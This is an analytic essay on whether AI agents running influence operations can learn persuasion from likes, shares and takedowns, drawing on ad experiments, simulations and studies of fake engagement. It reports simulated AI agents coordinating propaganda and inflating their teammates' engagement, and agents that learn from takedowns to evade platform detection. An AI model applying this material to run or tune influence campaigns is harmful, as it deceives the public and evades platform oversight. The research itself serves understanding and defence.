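US political campaigns avoid the delivery problem by testing their ads in survey experiments. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of these experiments, which the testing company Swayable ran in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 video ads from 51 campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, on more than 500,000 respondents. The dataset included every test that met the study's criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures.

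Each respondent watched either a campaign's ad or an unrelated public service video, for example about smoking, and then answered questions about the candidates. The software assigned the videos more or less at random. The effects on vote choice, in percentage points, were small:

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
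| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 2018 standard deviation is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. On average the spread is about half the size of the effect, so ads that are 50% more persuasive than the average one are common. But campaigns would have struggled to identify the better ads without testing. Hewitt and colleagues looked at features such as tone, emotion and who delivers the message, and almost none predicted success consistently from one set of elections to the next.

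They then simulated how many votes testing would add, using an estimate that television advertising wins one vote for every $200. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and about 6,600 with it. With $5 million, it would win 25,000 votes without testing and about 40,000 with it. These gains would require spending 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing ads.

The tests in the archive were probably too small to bring gains like these in a presidential race, where ads differ least. A presidential ad typically had about 700 viewers. Even if respondents' party and earlier views explained nine-tenths of the variation in their answers, the chance error in comparing two ads would be about 0.8 points, more than twice the true spread, so luck would affect which ad won more than quality would. At the prices Hewitt and colleagues assume, a campaign with $500,000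 could make ten ads for $15,000 each and show each one to 14,000 people at $2.50 per person, which would cut the error to about 0.2 points.

The simulation also assumes that an ad which does 50% better in a survey does 50% better in the field. Nobody has tested this, and according to the errata, effects in surveys are about 100 times those in the field. Hewitt and colleagues allow for the smaller average effect in the field, but the ranking of the ads could also change if, for instance, the ad with the largest immediate effect fades fastest. The researchers found some reassurance in earlier studies of policy ads, where the ads that did better in a first test also tended to do better in a second, six months later.

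Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports that the company tested ads for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025, and that the top 10% of ads could persuade people whatever the topic. Swayable sells these tests, and unless it corrected for the winner's curse, its top 10% will include some ads that scored well by chance.

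Despite these problems, surveys measure something closer to persuasion than clicks do. Upworthy's visitors clicked before reading the article, so a click could show that the headline had made them curious, but not that the article had persuaded them. Swayable's respondents said how they would vote after watching the ad.

Surveys are too expensive for testing at the speed that Schroeder and colleagues describe. At $2.50 a head, surveying the 78,000 people needed to detect a 1-point shift in opinion would cost about $195,000, so a thousand of these tests an hour would cost about $195 million. A swarm with a large enough audience could run that many tests on clicks, and if the tests were fair, the results would show which posts got more clicks but not which posts had changed anyone's vote.

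## How well do engagement metrics track real influence?

An agent that sees only clicks, likes and shares could learn to persuade if the posts that got more of them also changed more minds. A few studies have measured engagement and attitude change for the same messages. None found engagement to be a reliable guide to persuasion, and in several, the messages with the most engagement persuaded people least. Engagement is more useful to operators who want attention, followers or donations than to those who want votes.

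### When is a proxy good enough?

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A trial that waits to see whether a drug prevents strokes can take years, so researchers may measure blood pressure instead. They call this kind of proxy a surrogate endpoint.

A surrogate can correlate closely with the outcome and still mislead. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they gave many of these patients drugs to suppress the beats. A randomised trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the beats but raised the death rate. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, it can arise when analysts ignore causes that the surrogate and the outcome share. For example, a badly damaged heart can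 cause both irregular beats and death, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test for an effect on a surrogate should also work as a test for an effect on the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, breaks this down into three conditions. The surrogate must affect the outcome, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must also change the outcome. The third condition, which is the hardest to meet, is that the link between surrogate and outcome must be the same in every treatment group. For example, if blood pressure is a surrogate for stroke, doctors who know a patient's blood pressure should not be able to predict the risk of a stroke any better by learning which drug the patient took.

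For an influence operation, the "treatments" are different posts. Likes would meet the third condition only if a like indicated the same change of opinion on every post, whether a furious attack or a patient explanation. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which considers whether eye measurements can stand in for brain measurements, calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. A weaker standard is enough for an agent choosing between posts, but the changes that raise its likes must usually raise persuasion too.

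The economist Susan Athey and colleagues offer a more practical method, called a surrogate index. Researchers use older data to work out how several early measures together predict a later outcome, then apply that prediction to the early results of a new experiment. Athey and colleagues tried this on a Californian job-training programme, using employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

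An influence operator could in principle combine likes, comments, reading time and repeat visits into an index that estimates how posts affect beliefs. Building the index would require older records of how people engaged and what they later believed, which few operators have. The engagement measures would also have to capture every way a post affects beliefs, and their relationship to beliefs would have to stay the same in the new campaign. An agent that keeps inventing new kinds of posts is likely to change that relationship.

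### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure becomes less useful once someone optimises for it.

Part of the loss comes from picking extreme cases. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 posts and keeps the one with the most reactions. Let r be the correlation between reactions and persuasiveness, and assume that the two follow a joint normal distribution. A post that is z standard deviations above average in reactions will then, on average, be

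r × z

standard deviations above average in persuasiveness. The top post of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average in reactions. With a correlation of 0.3, it will be about 1 standard deviation more persuasive than the average post, which is a useful gain. With a correlation of zero the agent gains nothing, and with a correlation of −0.3 it would do better to choose a post at random.

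The correlation between likes and persuasion can also change. Among posts written without likes in mind, those that get more likes may also persuade more, because clear and interesting posts do better at both. An agent that rewrites posts to get more likes will soon find things that attract likes without persuading anyone, such as insulting the other side. The original correlation is then little evidence of how persuasive the new posts are. Retesting the most-liked posts on new readers weeds out those that were just lucky, but it doesn't solve this problem, because these posts really do get more likes.

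### What a reaction can mean

A like, share or comment doesn't necessarily mean that a post influenced someone. People may like a post because they already agree with it, know its author, or like most posts out of habit. They may share it to make fun of it, or comment because they are furious. Researchers who have only engagement data face this uncertainty too. *Multi-element Persuasion in Social Media Health Communication* (2026) compares health posts by their likes, comments and shares, and warns that these don't directly measure changes in attitudes or behaviour.

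The absence of a like is just as ambiguous. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports a survey of X users after the platform stopped showing them who had liked a post. They were less likely to like posts on topics that could hurt their reputation than posts on safer topics, whether or not others could see their likes. An agent that compared topics by likes might therefore underestimate how much readers cared about a sensitive one.

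*The Influence of the Vocal Few* shows how differently two engagement metrics can rank the same audiences. The researchers worked with Color of Change, a US racial justice organisation, and advertised posts on racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users:

| | Strongly Democratic areas | Strongly Republican areas |
|---|---|---|
| People who reacted with one click, such as a like | 10% | 7.5% |
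| People who commented | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| People who left a supportive comment | About 0.3% | About 0.3% |
| Comments that took a conservative position | 55% | 75% |

Neither the number of comments nor the number of one-click reactions shows whether the posts changed anyone's mind. An agent that counted comments would have concluded that the posts did best in Republican areas, where most of the comments attacked them, while one that counted reactions would have chosen Democratic areas, where many people probably agreed with the posts already.

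Some invented numbers show how an agent could choose the wrong post. Two posts each reach 10,000 people, made up of 4,000 supporters of a policy, 4,000 undecided people and 2,000 opponents. One post rallies supporters by attacking the other side, and the other explains the case for the policy:

| | Rallying post: reactions | Rallying post: minds changed | Explanatory post: reactions | Explanatory post: minds changed |
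|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 400 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Undecided | 40 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Opponents | 160 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 600 | 20 | 240 | 90 |

The rallying post gets two and a half times as many reactions as the explanatory post, mostly from people who already agree and from opponents who are angry or joking, but the explanatory post changes four and a half times as many minds. An agent that counted only undecided people's reactions would correctly choose the explanatory post, but platforms don't label anyone as undecided, so the agent would have to use people's earlier posts to guess who was.

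### Viral ads

Advertisers have the best data on this question. *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads* (Tucker, 2014) studied 396 video ads from 2010 campaigns on YouTube and similar sites. About 60 people took part in each ad's test. Half watched the ad and half watched an ad for something else, and then all of them said how likely they were to buy the product. The full dataset has 24,367 responses.

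On average, watching an ad raised the share of people who said they were likely to buy by 6.6 percentage points. But an ad was about 10% less persuasive for every extra million views it had received. The result held when Tucker left out people who had already seen or heard of the ad, so boredom alone doesn't explain it. Tucker suggests that some ads attracted views by being outrageous, which got people's attention but put them off the product.

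View counts were still a reasonable guide to how many people an ad persuaded, because a slightly weaker ad that reaches a million more people usually persuades more people overall. Tucker roughly estimates that total persuasion kept rising until an ad had three to four million views, which only 6% of the ads reached. But the counts were a poor guide to which ad would most persuade the next viewer, which an agent needs to know when deciding what to post next.

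Comments were more informative than views alone. Ads with many comments as well as many views didn't become less persuasive, and neither did ads whose comments mentioned the product by name. Viewers tended to find these ads funny and were less likely to find them outrageous. An agent selling deodorant could therefore learn something from the comments. The same method might fail in politics, since most of the comments on the racial justice posts were hostile.

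In *Valuable Virality*, Akpinar and Berger (2017) counted the shares of 240 online video ads over six months. Nearly a third of the ads got no shares, and people shared emotional ads more than informative ones. In laboratory experiments, however, informative ads did more to improve people's opinion of the brand and their interest in buying.

Some emotional ads did well on both sharing and persuasion, because the brand was an essential part of the story. But among the emotional ads in the field data, making the brand essential had no detectable effect on shares. An agent that saw only share counts therefore couldn't tell the emotional ads that helped the brand from those that merely entertained people.

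### Political messages

Coffman's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* describes a similar comparison for politics. The non-profit Harmony Labs promoted 18 progressive videos on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Swayable, which tests campaign ads, then ran randomised experiments with 10,000 people to measure how much each video changed opinions. It found no correlation between engagement and persuasion.

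One of the most engaging videos showed crying children being separated from their undocumented parents. It left the most conservative viewers less supportive of DACA, a programme that protects people brought to the United States illegally as children. A much less engaging video, full of sarcasm and emojis, made even those viewers more supportive.

The finding suits Swayable's business, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate link. Its 10,000 participants were spread over 18 videos, or about 560 per video. If half of each group saw an unrelated video instead, the typical chance error on a yes-or-no question would be about 4 percentage points. That is larger than the effect of most campaign ads and could hide a real correlation.

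In an even smaller but better-known test during the 2020 US election, the Democratic group Priorities USA tested five ads by the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group, on voters in battleground states, showing each ad to 683 people. TheWrap's *Lincoln Project Ads Failed to Turn Battleground State Republicans Into Biden Voters* reports that the most viral ad, with over 116,000 retweets and 210,000 likes, was the least persuasive. This shows that an ad can be very popular on Twitter and still be weak at persuading voters. Fox News' *Ben Shapiro calls The Lincoln Project an 'incredible grift'* quotes a correlation of −0.3 between Twitter engagement and persuasion. With only five ads, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.9 and 0.8, so this number is almost worthless as evidence of a general pattern.

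A much larger study of climate messages found that sharing and other responses can move in opposite directions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested several kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to arouse negative emotions increased sharing the most, by 12.1%, but it also reduced the effort people put into a tree-planting task and lowered support for climate policy among sceptics. Other messages did the most to strengthen climate beliefs and policy support, but by only 2.3% and 2.6%.

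The second stage of *The Influence of the Vocal Few* gives the strongest evidence because the researchers varied only the comments shown under each post. They showed racial justice posts to about a million other Facebook users with two opposing comments, two supportive comments, one of each, or none. Compared with no comments, opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by 43% and link clicks by 15%. Supportive comments had no clear effect on either.

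The researchers then ran a survey experiment with 3,868 people to see how similar comments affected attitudes. The opposing comments moved people 0.12 standard deviations away from the organisation's position and cut the share who pledged to donate to it from 73% to about 68%. The same change raised engagement and lowered support, which is the surrogate paradox in a social media setting.

Most of the extra reactions to Facebook posts with opposing comments were supportive, possibly because people who agreed with the posts wanted to answer the critics. An agent that counted only likes and friendly comments would therefore have missed the problem and still rated these posts as the most successful.

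The harm to attitudes was probably much smaller on Facebook than in the survey. Everyone in the survey saw the comments, but Facebook users had to open them, and only about 0.3% of the people reached did. For a fundraiser, the extra clicks might make up for the harm. If 15% more people visited the donation page and each was 7% less likely to give, the organisation would get about 7% more donors, provided the extra visitors were as generous as the others.

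### Simulated campaigns

A simulation can record belief changes that a real operator never sees. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social platform where language models acted as 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 influence operators guided by an AI manager. One campaign tried to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and the other tried to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching run without operators.

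Each simulated user held each belief as a number from 0 to 10. When a user saw a post, a language model judged whether it was relevant and how persuasive it was. A fixed formula then changed the belief by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × user's openness to change × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

The direction is positive or negative depending on which way the post argues. The repetition weight falls as a user sees the same post again, down to a set minimum. The campaigns produced these results:

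| | Insects and Russia | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users reached | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| Engagement rate | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Measured posts by ordinary users that were on the target topics | 3.9% | 42.6% |
| Processed exposures that changed a belief | 29% for insects, 34% for Russia | 90% |
| Movement towards the target | 0.132 for insects, 0.130 for Russia | 0.336 |

Both campaigns reached the same share of users. The campaign against public institutions got less engagement than the other but shifted beliefs roughly two and a half times as much. An operator who judged the two by engagement would have wrongly concluded that the other campaign was more influential.

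Olejnik and colleagues interpret the campaigns separately because they differed in content, direction and the number of beliefs they targeted. Engagement also varied so much from run to run that the gap between 2.01 and 1.76 could be chance. Because the audience was simulated and the researchers chose the formula, the results don't estimate how much real people's beliefs would change. But they show that a large difference in belief change may not show up in reach and engagement, even in a simulation simple enough to measure completely.

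How much users posted about a topic was a better, though imperfect, guide to how far beliefs moved. Users posted far more about the target topic in the campaign that moved beliefs further. In the other campaign, they posted roughly three times as much about trust in Russia as about eating insects, yet beliefs on the two topics moved by almost the same amount.

In the simulation Olejnik describes in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, the AI manager had a big advantage over any real operator because its reports included the changes in users' beliefs. The campaign used its measurements of progress to decide what to do next, so it could move on when it had met its goal or return to an earlier phase if it hadn't. A real operator would have to make those decisions from likes, shares and comments, so the simulation can't show how well such a manager would do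 in a real campaign.

A simulation from May 2026 measured reach and belief change separately. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, created a network of 1,000 simulated users and varied the share of accounts that the operation controlled from 0% to 45%. A language model answered questions about the campaign's claim on behalf of each user the operation had reached, both before and after that user saw its posts. The researchers compared three strategies:

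| Strategy | Reach | Change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new claim | Low with few accounts, over 80% when the operation controlled 30% of accounts | Small unless the operation controlled many accounts |
| Amplify a claim that was already popular | Usually over 80% | Little beyond what happened without the operation |
| Reply to a popular claim with an opposing one | Usually over 90% | The largest of the three |

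Amplifying and replying both reached most of the network, so an operator could hardly have told from reach alone which strategy was changing beliefs. Agreement with the amplified claim also rose in runs with no operation, so an operator could easily have credited the operation with a rise that would have happened without it.

Each strategy dealt with a different topic, which may explain some of the difference in belief change. The replies concerned the war in Ukraine, for example, while the amplified claims concerned relations between China, Europe and the United States. The network also had no moderation or recommendation system, both of which strongly affect what people see on real platforms.

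### Which aims does engagement measure well?

Engagement misleads an operator much less when the operator mainly wants attention. The table assumes that real people produced the engagement:

| Aim | What engagement shows |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Views are almost the outcome itself |
| Recruiting followers | New follows are the outcome, though some followers may never read another post |
| Harassment | The number of hostile replies a target receives is part of the harm |
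| Setting the agenda | Shares and mentions are close to the outcome, but people might have discussed the topic anyway |
| Donations and sign-ups | Clicks are one step away, and the operator can usually count the outcome too |
| Votes | Very little |
| Settled beliefs | Very little |

The Lincoln Project's co-founder Reed Galen defended its viral ads by pointing to aims near the top of this list. He told the Daily Beast that the ads that drew the most attention were for an "audience of one", Donald Trump, and were meant to distract and anger him and his campaign. Twitter also helped the group influence press coverage and energise its 2.7 million followers. The group often didn't post its ads for swing-state voters there. If that was the plan, 116,000 retweets were a good sign even though the ad persuaded few voters. Galen gave this explanation after the disappointing test results came out,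 so it may partly be an excuse.

Even when an operator only wants attention, engagement metrics may not show how much of it the operator caused. *Predicting Engagement with the Internet Research Agency's Facebook and Instagram Campaigns* (2020) looks at which of the Russian agency's posts got the most engagement around the 2016 election. Shorter posts got more engagement, and Instagram posts with more than a few hashtags got less. But the study concludes that the engagement can't be firmly attributed to the agency alone, because other factors may have led people both to see the posts and to react to them. People already angry about immigration, for example, might have reacted just as much to an American page on the subject.

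A low view count is more informative about votes than a high one, because a post with 57 views can't have swung an election, while a million views is compatible with almost any result. Before the 2018 US elections, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose which Florida ZIP codes would get a political group's pro-Democratic ads on Facebook and Instagram. People saw the ads over 1.1 million times. The estimated effect on vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85, so the ads could have gained the Democrats about a point and a half or lost them as much.

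Engagement is an even worse guide to settled beliefs, because most of it comes before anyone can know whether an effect will last. In Akpinar and Berger's sample, 65% of the shares that ads received over six months came in the first month. An agent that relied on the first month's likes and shares would not know if the effect later faded, as most of it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up.

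## What happens to the signal when the engagement is fake?

Likes and comments are weak evidence of persuasion even when they come from real people. If most of them come from bots, an operator may not even be able to tell which of two posts real people preferred. Inauthentic engagement, which comes from fake, automated or paid accounts, misleads a political operator much as scambaiters mislead a fraudster.

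### Four sources of fake engagement

| Source | Can the operator subtract it? |
|---|---|
| The operation's own accounts | Yes, if it records everything they do |
| Engagement it buys | Partly, because it knows what it ordered but not exactly what arrived |
| Unrelated bots | No, it can only guess which accounts are bots |
| Other operations | No, unless they share their lists of accounts |

Unrelated bots can turn up without anyone ordering them. *Paying for Likes?* (2014) describes an experiment with Facebook pages designed to put off real users, some of which were promoted through Facebook's own advertising service. Even the accounts that liked the pages promoted this way differed markedly from typical Facebook users. The study is old, and a page that puts off real users will attract an unusual crowd, but the result suggests that an honest advertiser may get some fake likes too.

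Some of the fake engagement may come from other operations that support the same cause. TikTok found a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that posted comments supporting a Romanian party and the presidential candidate Călin Georgescu, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Anyone else promoting Georgescu who counted friendly comments couldn't have known how many came from this network.

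A rival can also fake a lack of interest. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of a bot that repeatedly searches for terms that bring up a certain ad and never clicks on it. The ad then looks unpopular, so the advertising system shows a competitor's ad instead.

### What fake engagement costs and how long it lasts

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see whether platforms catch it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on its latest experiment, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and bought engagement for them from ten sellers. They got 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and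 16,025 shares from about 30,000 accounts. They put the cost at €252, or about one cent for every four items, although they give the same figure elsewhere for a separate test with paid ads. On X, €10 would buy 156,000 views.

Much of this engagement was still there weeks later:

| Platform | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 82% |
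| YouTube | 56% | 55% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% |
| TikTok | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) | 4% |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% |

VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all of the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. A post's engagement count can therefore include activity from accounts that no longer exist. An operator who checked the counts after a month would see a large drop on X and none on Bluesky, and might wrongly conclude that the audience on X had lost interest.

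An operator can't count real comments by subtracting the fake ones it ordered, because the number of fake comments that appear can differ greatly from the order. In the test with ads, the Instagram ads had 340% of the fake comments that the researchers had paid for after three days. The figure was about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube, under 1% on Facebook and zero on TikTok. An operator that ordered 100 comments on Instagram and got 340 would attribute 240 bot comments to real people. On X, it would subtract 100 from about 25 and get a negative number.

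Fake engagement can also overwhelm the real response. The ads cost €130 and brought 206,234 views and 200 likes. For another €121, the researchers bought 17,442 fake comments, or 87 for every like.

The researchers also tested how much of the work AI could do. Their system used GPT-4o to write posts, generated matching pictures and videos of an invented person, and published them on every platform without further human help. The test shows that AI can run accounts cheaply, but not that it can learn which posts work. People had written the instructions for the posts in advance, and the researchers don't say that the system used the results to choose what to post next.

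For the same report, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, compared bots from 2018 to 2023 with more recent ones. The older bots mostly interacted with one another. Many newer ones use AI to write comments that fit the conversation under a journalist's or influencer's post. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing the incident as fake. That figure depends on the company's own software and analysts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that a few well-placed AI comments can shape opinions better than a large network of isolated bots, but they didn't measure opinions.

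Newer bots that answer an agent's arguments are a bigger problem than older ones if the agent is trying to learn from replies. The agent can filter out an account that posts the same sentence 500 times, but a relevant reply looks like interest from a real person, so the agent may spend weeks trying to persuade another operation's bot.

### How bots can reverse a test result

Suppose an agent compares two versions of a post, and bots respond to both:

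| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from people | 20 | 30 |
| Responses from bots | 300 | 250 |
| Total the agent sees | 320 | 280 |

People prefer version B, but the totals favour version A. If r is the number of real responses and b the number from bots, the totals favour the wrong version whenever

b(A) − b(B) > r(B) − r(A)

In this example, the bots' extra 50 responses to A outweigh B's real lead of 10.

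If the bots instead added about 300 responses to each version, B would win on average, by 330 to 320. The agent would still have trouble seeing this, because the number of bot responses would vary by chance. If all responses arrive independently, each count has a variance equal to its average. Without bots, the agent would then have to run the test about 4 times to have an 80% chance of detecting B's lead. With the bots, it would have to run it about 51 times. The bots slow the agent down, but with enough data it still finds the right answer.

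More data doesn't help when the bots favour A by 300 to 250. After about three repeats, the agent will probably conclude that A is better, and each further repeat will make it more certain.

Bots could easily treat two versions of a post differently, for example by reacting to certain keywords or being active at certain hours. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought the same engagement for AI-generated and human-made posts. It arrived faster on the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, but faster on the human-made ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. An agent that compared the two kinds of post after a day would partly be measuring how fast the sellers delivered.

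Fake responses do the most damage early in a test. Some bandit algorithms try every version for a while, then permanently drop those that seem worse. Lykouris and colleagues show that a small number of corrupted early results can make such an algorithm drop the best version. Because the algorithm never tries that version again, later results can't correct the mistake.

Their remedy is to run several learners at once, some fast and some slow. The slow learners use only a small random sample of the results, so they take in few fake ones, and they can overrule the fast learners. The algorithm's losses grow in proportion to the amount of corruption. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that learns as fast as possible from clean data can't do much better than this. But they designed the method for cases where only a small share of the data is fake. In the example above, bot responses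 outnumber real ones by 11 to 1, so the guarantee is of very little use.

### How agents can reward their own applause

Engagement from an operation's own accounts should be the easiest to subtract, but AI agents won't necessarily subtract it. In a simulation by Orlando and colleagues, mostly at the University of Southern California, ten agents promoted a campaign and 40 acted as ordinary users, all running on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the ordinary users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. In each of the 50 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others.

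The promoters aimed most of their activity at one another:

| What the promoters had | Re-shares of teammates' posts | Comments on teammates' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shared goal | 82% | 48% |
| The names of their teammates | 96% | 63% |
| Names, engagement reports and a joint strategy | 94% | 65% |

Promoters who didn't know who their teammates were still gave them 82% of their re-shares, although teammates made up only 9 of the 49 other accounts (18%). This was probably because the promoters looked for posts that supported their candidate, and their teammates had written most of those. Hiding teammates' identities from the agents therefore wouldn't stop them from inflating their own engagement numbers.

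In the version with engagement reports, each promoter proposed three ideas at every review, and a separate agent combined them into a ranked list of five. The promoters repeatedly recommended boosting posts that had already done well, for example by re-sharing and replying to posts from agents with high engagement. In the version where they knew only their teammates' names, one promoter said it was repeating a message that "has already gained some engagement and support".

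Suppose ordinary users re-share one post once and another three times. A promoter happens to re-share the first post, and its teammates see this and join in, until nine promoters have re-shared it. The first post now has ten re-shares to the second's three. At the next review the first post looks like the success, so the promoters write more like it and miss that ordinary users preferred the second.

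Orlando and colleagues didn't check whether the promoters ever dropped a post that ordinary users preferred, so this loop is an inference from the reasons the agents gave. Ordinary users re-shared more of the promoters' posts when the promoters coordinated, so the fake engagement may also have helped. The university reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) that the researchers later got consistent results with 500 agents.

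An operator could break the feedback loop by removing its own accounts' activity from the figures before the agents see them. In the simulation, the reports also listed recent interactions between the promoters, so the agents had at least some of the information they needed to exclude that activity themselves. A contractor may prefer to keep the inflated figures because they look better in a report to its funder.

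### Can fake engagement win real viewers?

An operator could reply that fake likes add error to the data but may also bring a post real viewers, because platforms tend to show people posts that are already popular. People may also pay more attention to a post that others seem to like.

Experiments give some support to both ideas. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) studied 93,019 posts on Reddit, where users vote posts up or down and the site ranks them partly by score. They randomly gave each post one upvote, one downvote or neither, and checked the scores four days later. Not counting the researchers' own vote, the upvoted posts scored 11% higher on average than the untouched ones. A few hits dominate Reddit scores and make averages unreliable, but the difference was clearer without the top 1% of posts. A single upvote didn't reliably help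 comments.

An upvote on Reddit changes both a post's position and the score people see. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which false upvotes raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. According to Glenski and Weninger, the site in that experiment ordered comments only by time, so the votes must have worked by changing people's opinions of the comments rather than the comments' position on the page.

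*The Influence of the Vocal Few* also isolates the effect of seeing comments, because the researchers paid for the posts' reach and a ranking boost can't easily explain the results. Displaying two comments under a post raised later engagement by 13%. More people clicked to expand the post whether the comments were supportive or hostile, because they could see that there were comments before they could read them. Real users wrote these comments, but convincing fakes would probably have the same effect.

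Fake engagement may attract real engagement only briefly. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) studies a site where programmers share code and give projects stars, which are similar to likes. When a project gained 1% more fake stars, it typically gained 0.07% more real ones the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was followed by gains of 0.36% and 0.15%. After two months, projects with a history of fake stars tended to gain slightly fewer real ones. The study didn't randomise which projects got fake stars, so the later decline may simply reflect the poor quality of projects whose owners buy them.

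If fake engagement does win real viewers, it makes testing even harder. Suppose that, of the two versions, 3% of people who see B respond and 2% of those who see A do. B reaches 1,000 people and gets 30 responses. The bots push A up the ranking, so it reaches 2,000 people and gets 40. An agent that subtracted every bot response would still choose A by total responses, although people prefer B. It would have to compare responses per real viewer, and bots inflate view counts too.

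To measure how much fake engagement adds to real reach, a researcher would have to assign it at random to otherwise similar posts and count only real people's views and responses. If those rise, the fake engagement has attracted real attention and not just distorted the count. A platform could separate the effect of ranking from the effect of visible popularity by letting fake votes affect a post's position without displaying them, or by displaying them without letting them affect its position. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a smaller experiment like this, in which 585 people browsed screenshots of a Reddit feed that varied both a post's rank and its signs of popularity. Screenshots can be used to test how people react to a post's position, but not how far fake votes would move it on the real site.

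Nobody has published that kind of evidence for the best-known political case, Romania's 2024 presidential election. Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, concluded that his sudden visibility on TikTok seemed to come from coordinated manipulation of the recommendation algorithm, including masses of videos and comments with chosen hashtags. Romania Insider's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* adds that the campaign secretly paid influencers, who could have brought him real viewers without any bots.

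bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* describes a report by US lawmakers which says that TikTok told the authorities it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts. That may refer to a different network or period from the 27,217 accounts that TikTok disclosed. Either way, a count of fake accounts can't settle how many real viewers they brought him. TikTok could estimate this by rerunning its recommendations without the fake comments, but outsiders don't have the data to do so.

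## Are account takedowns a clearer signal than changed opinions?

In a takedown, a platform or AI provider removes or bans accounts, pages or content. This is usually a much clearer signal than a changed opinion, because an operator can see that an account is gone but can't see what its readers believe. However, a takedown is evidence only of detection, so an agent that learns mainly from takedowns will get better at keeping its accounts online and may do so without persuading anyone.

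### How clear is a takedown?

| | Takedown | Changed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the agent? | Yes, if the platform removes the account openly | Only if someone asks |
| Speed | Often days | Minutes to months, and the change may fade |
| Noise | Low | High |
| Which action caused it? | Something about one account or its network | Any message, or none |
| Can others fake it? | They can sometimes trigger one | People can lie when asked |
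| Cost of collecting it | The lost account | A large survey |

Within a week, the operators of a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, had plenty of evidence that platforms were detecting their accounts but almost none about whether they were changing opinions. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user later asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The posts that OpenAI could find had almost no audience. One YouTube channel's videos had at most four views each, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108.

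An agent also needs far fewer cases to learn from takedowns than from changed opinions. Suppose a platform removes 20% of one kind of account in the first week and 40% of another. About 80 accounts of each kind are enough to detect that difference, by the same formula that gave 39,000 people per group for a 1-point shift in opinion.

That calculation assumes that the platform judges each account separately, which Meta tries not to do. According to Meta's *Security* page, the company takes down each hostile network as a whole to make it harder for the operators to return. If ρ is the correlation between the fates of any two accounts, n accounts provide only as much information as

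n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 200 accounts are worth about 10. If the platform always removes all 200 together, they are worth one.

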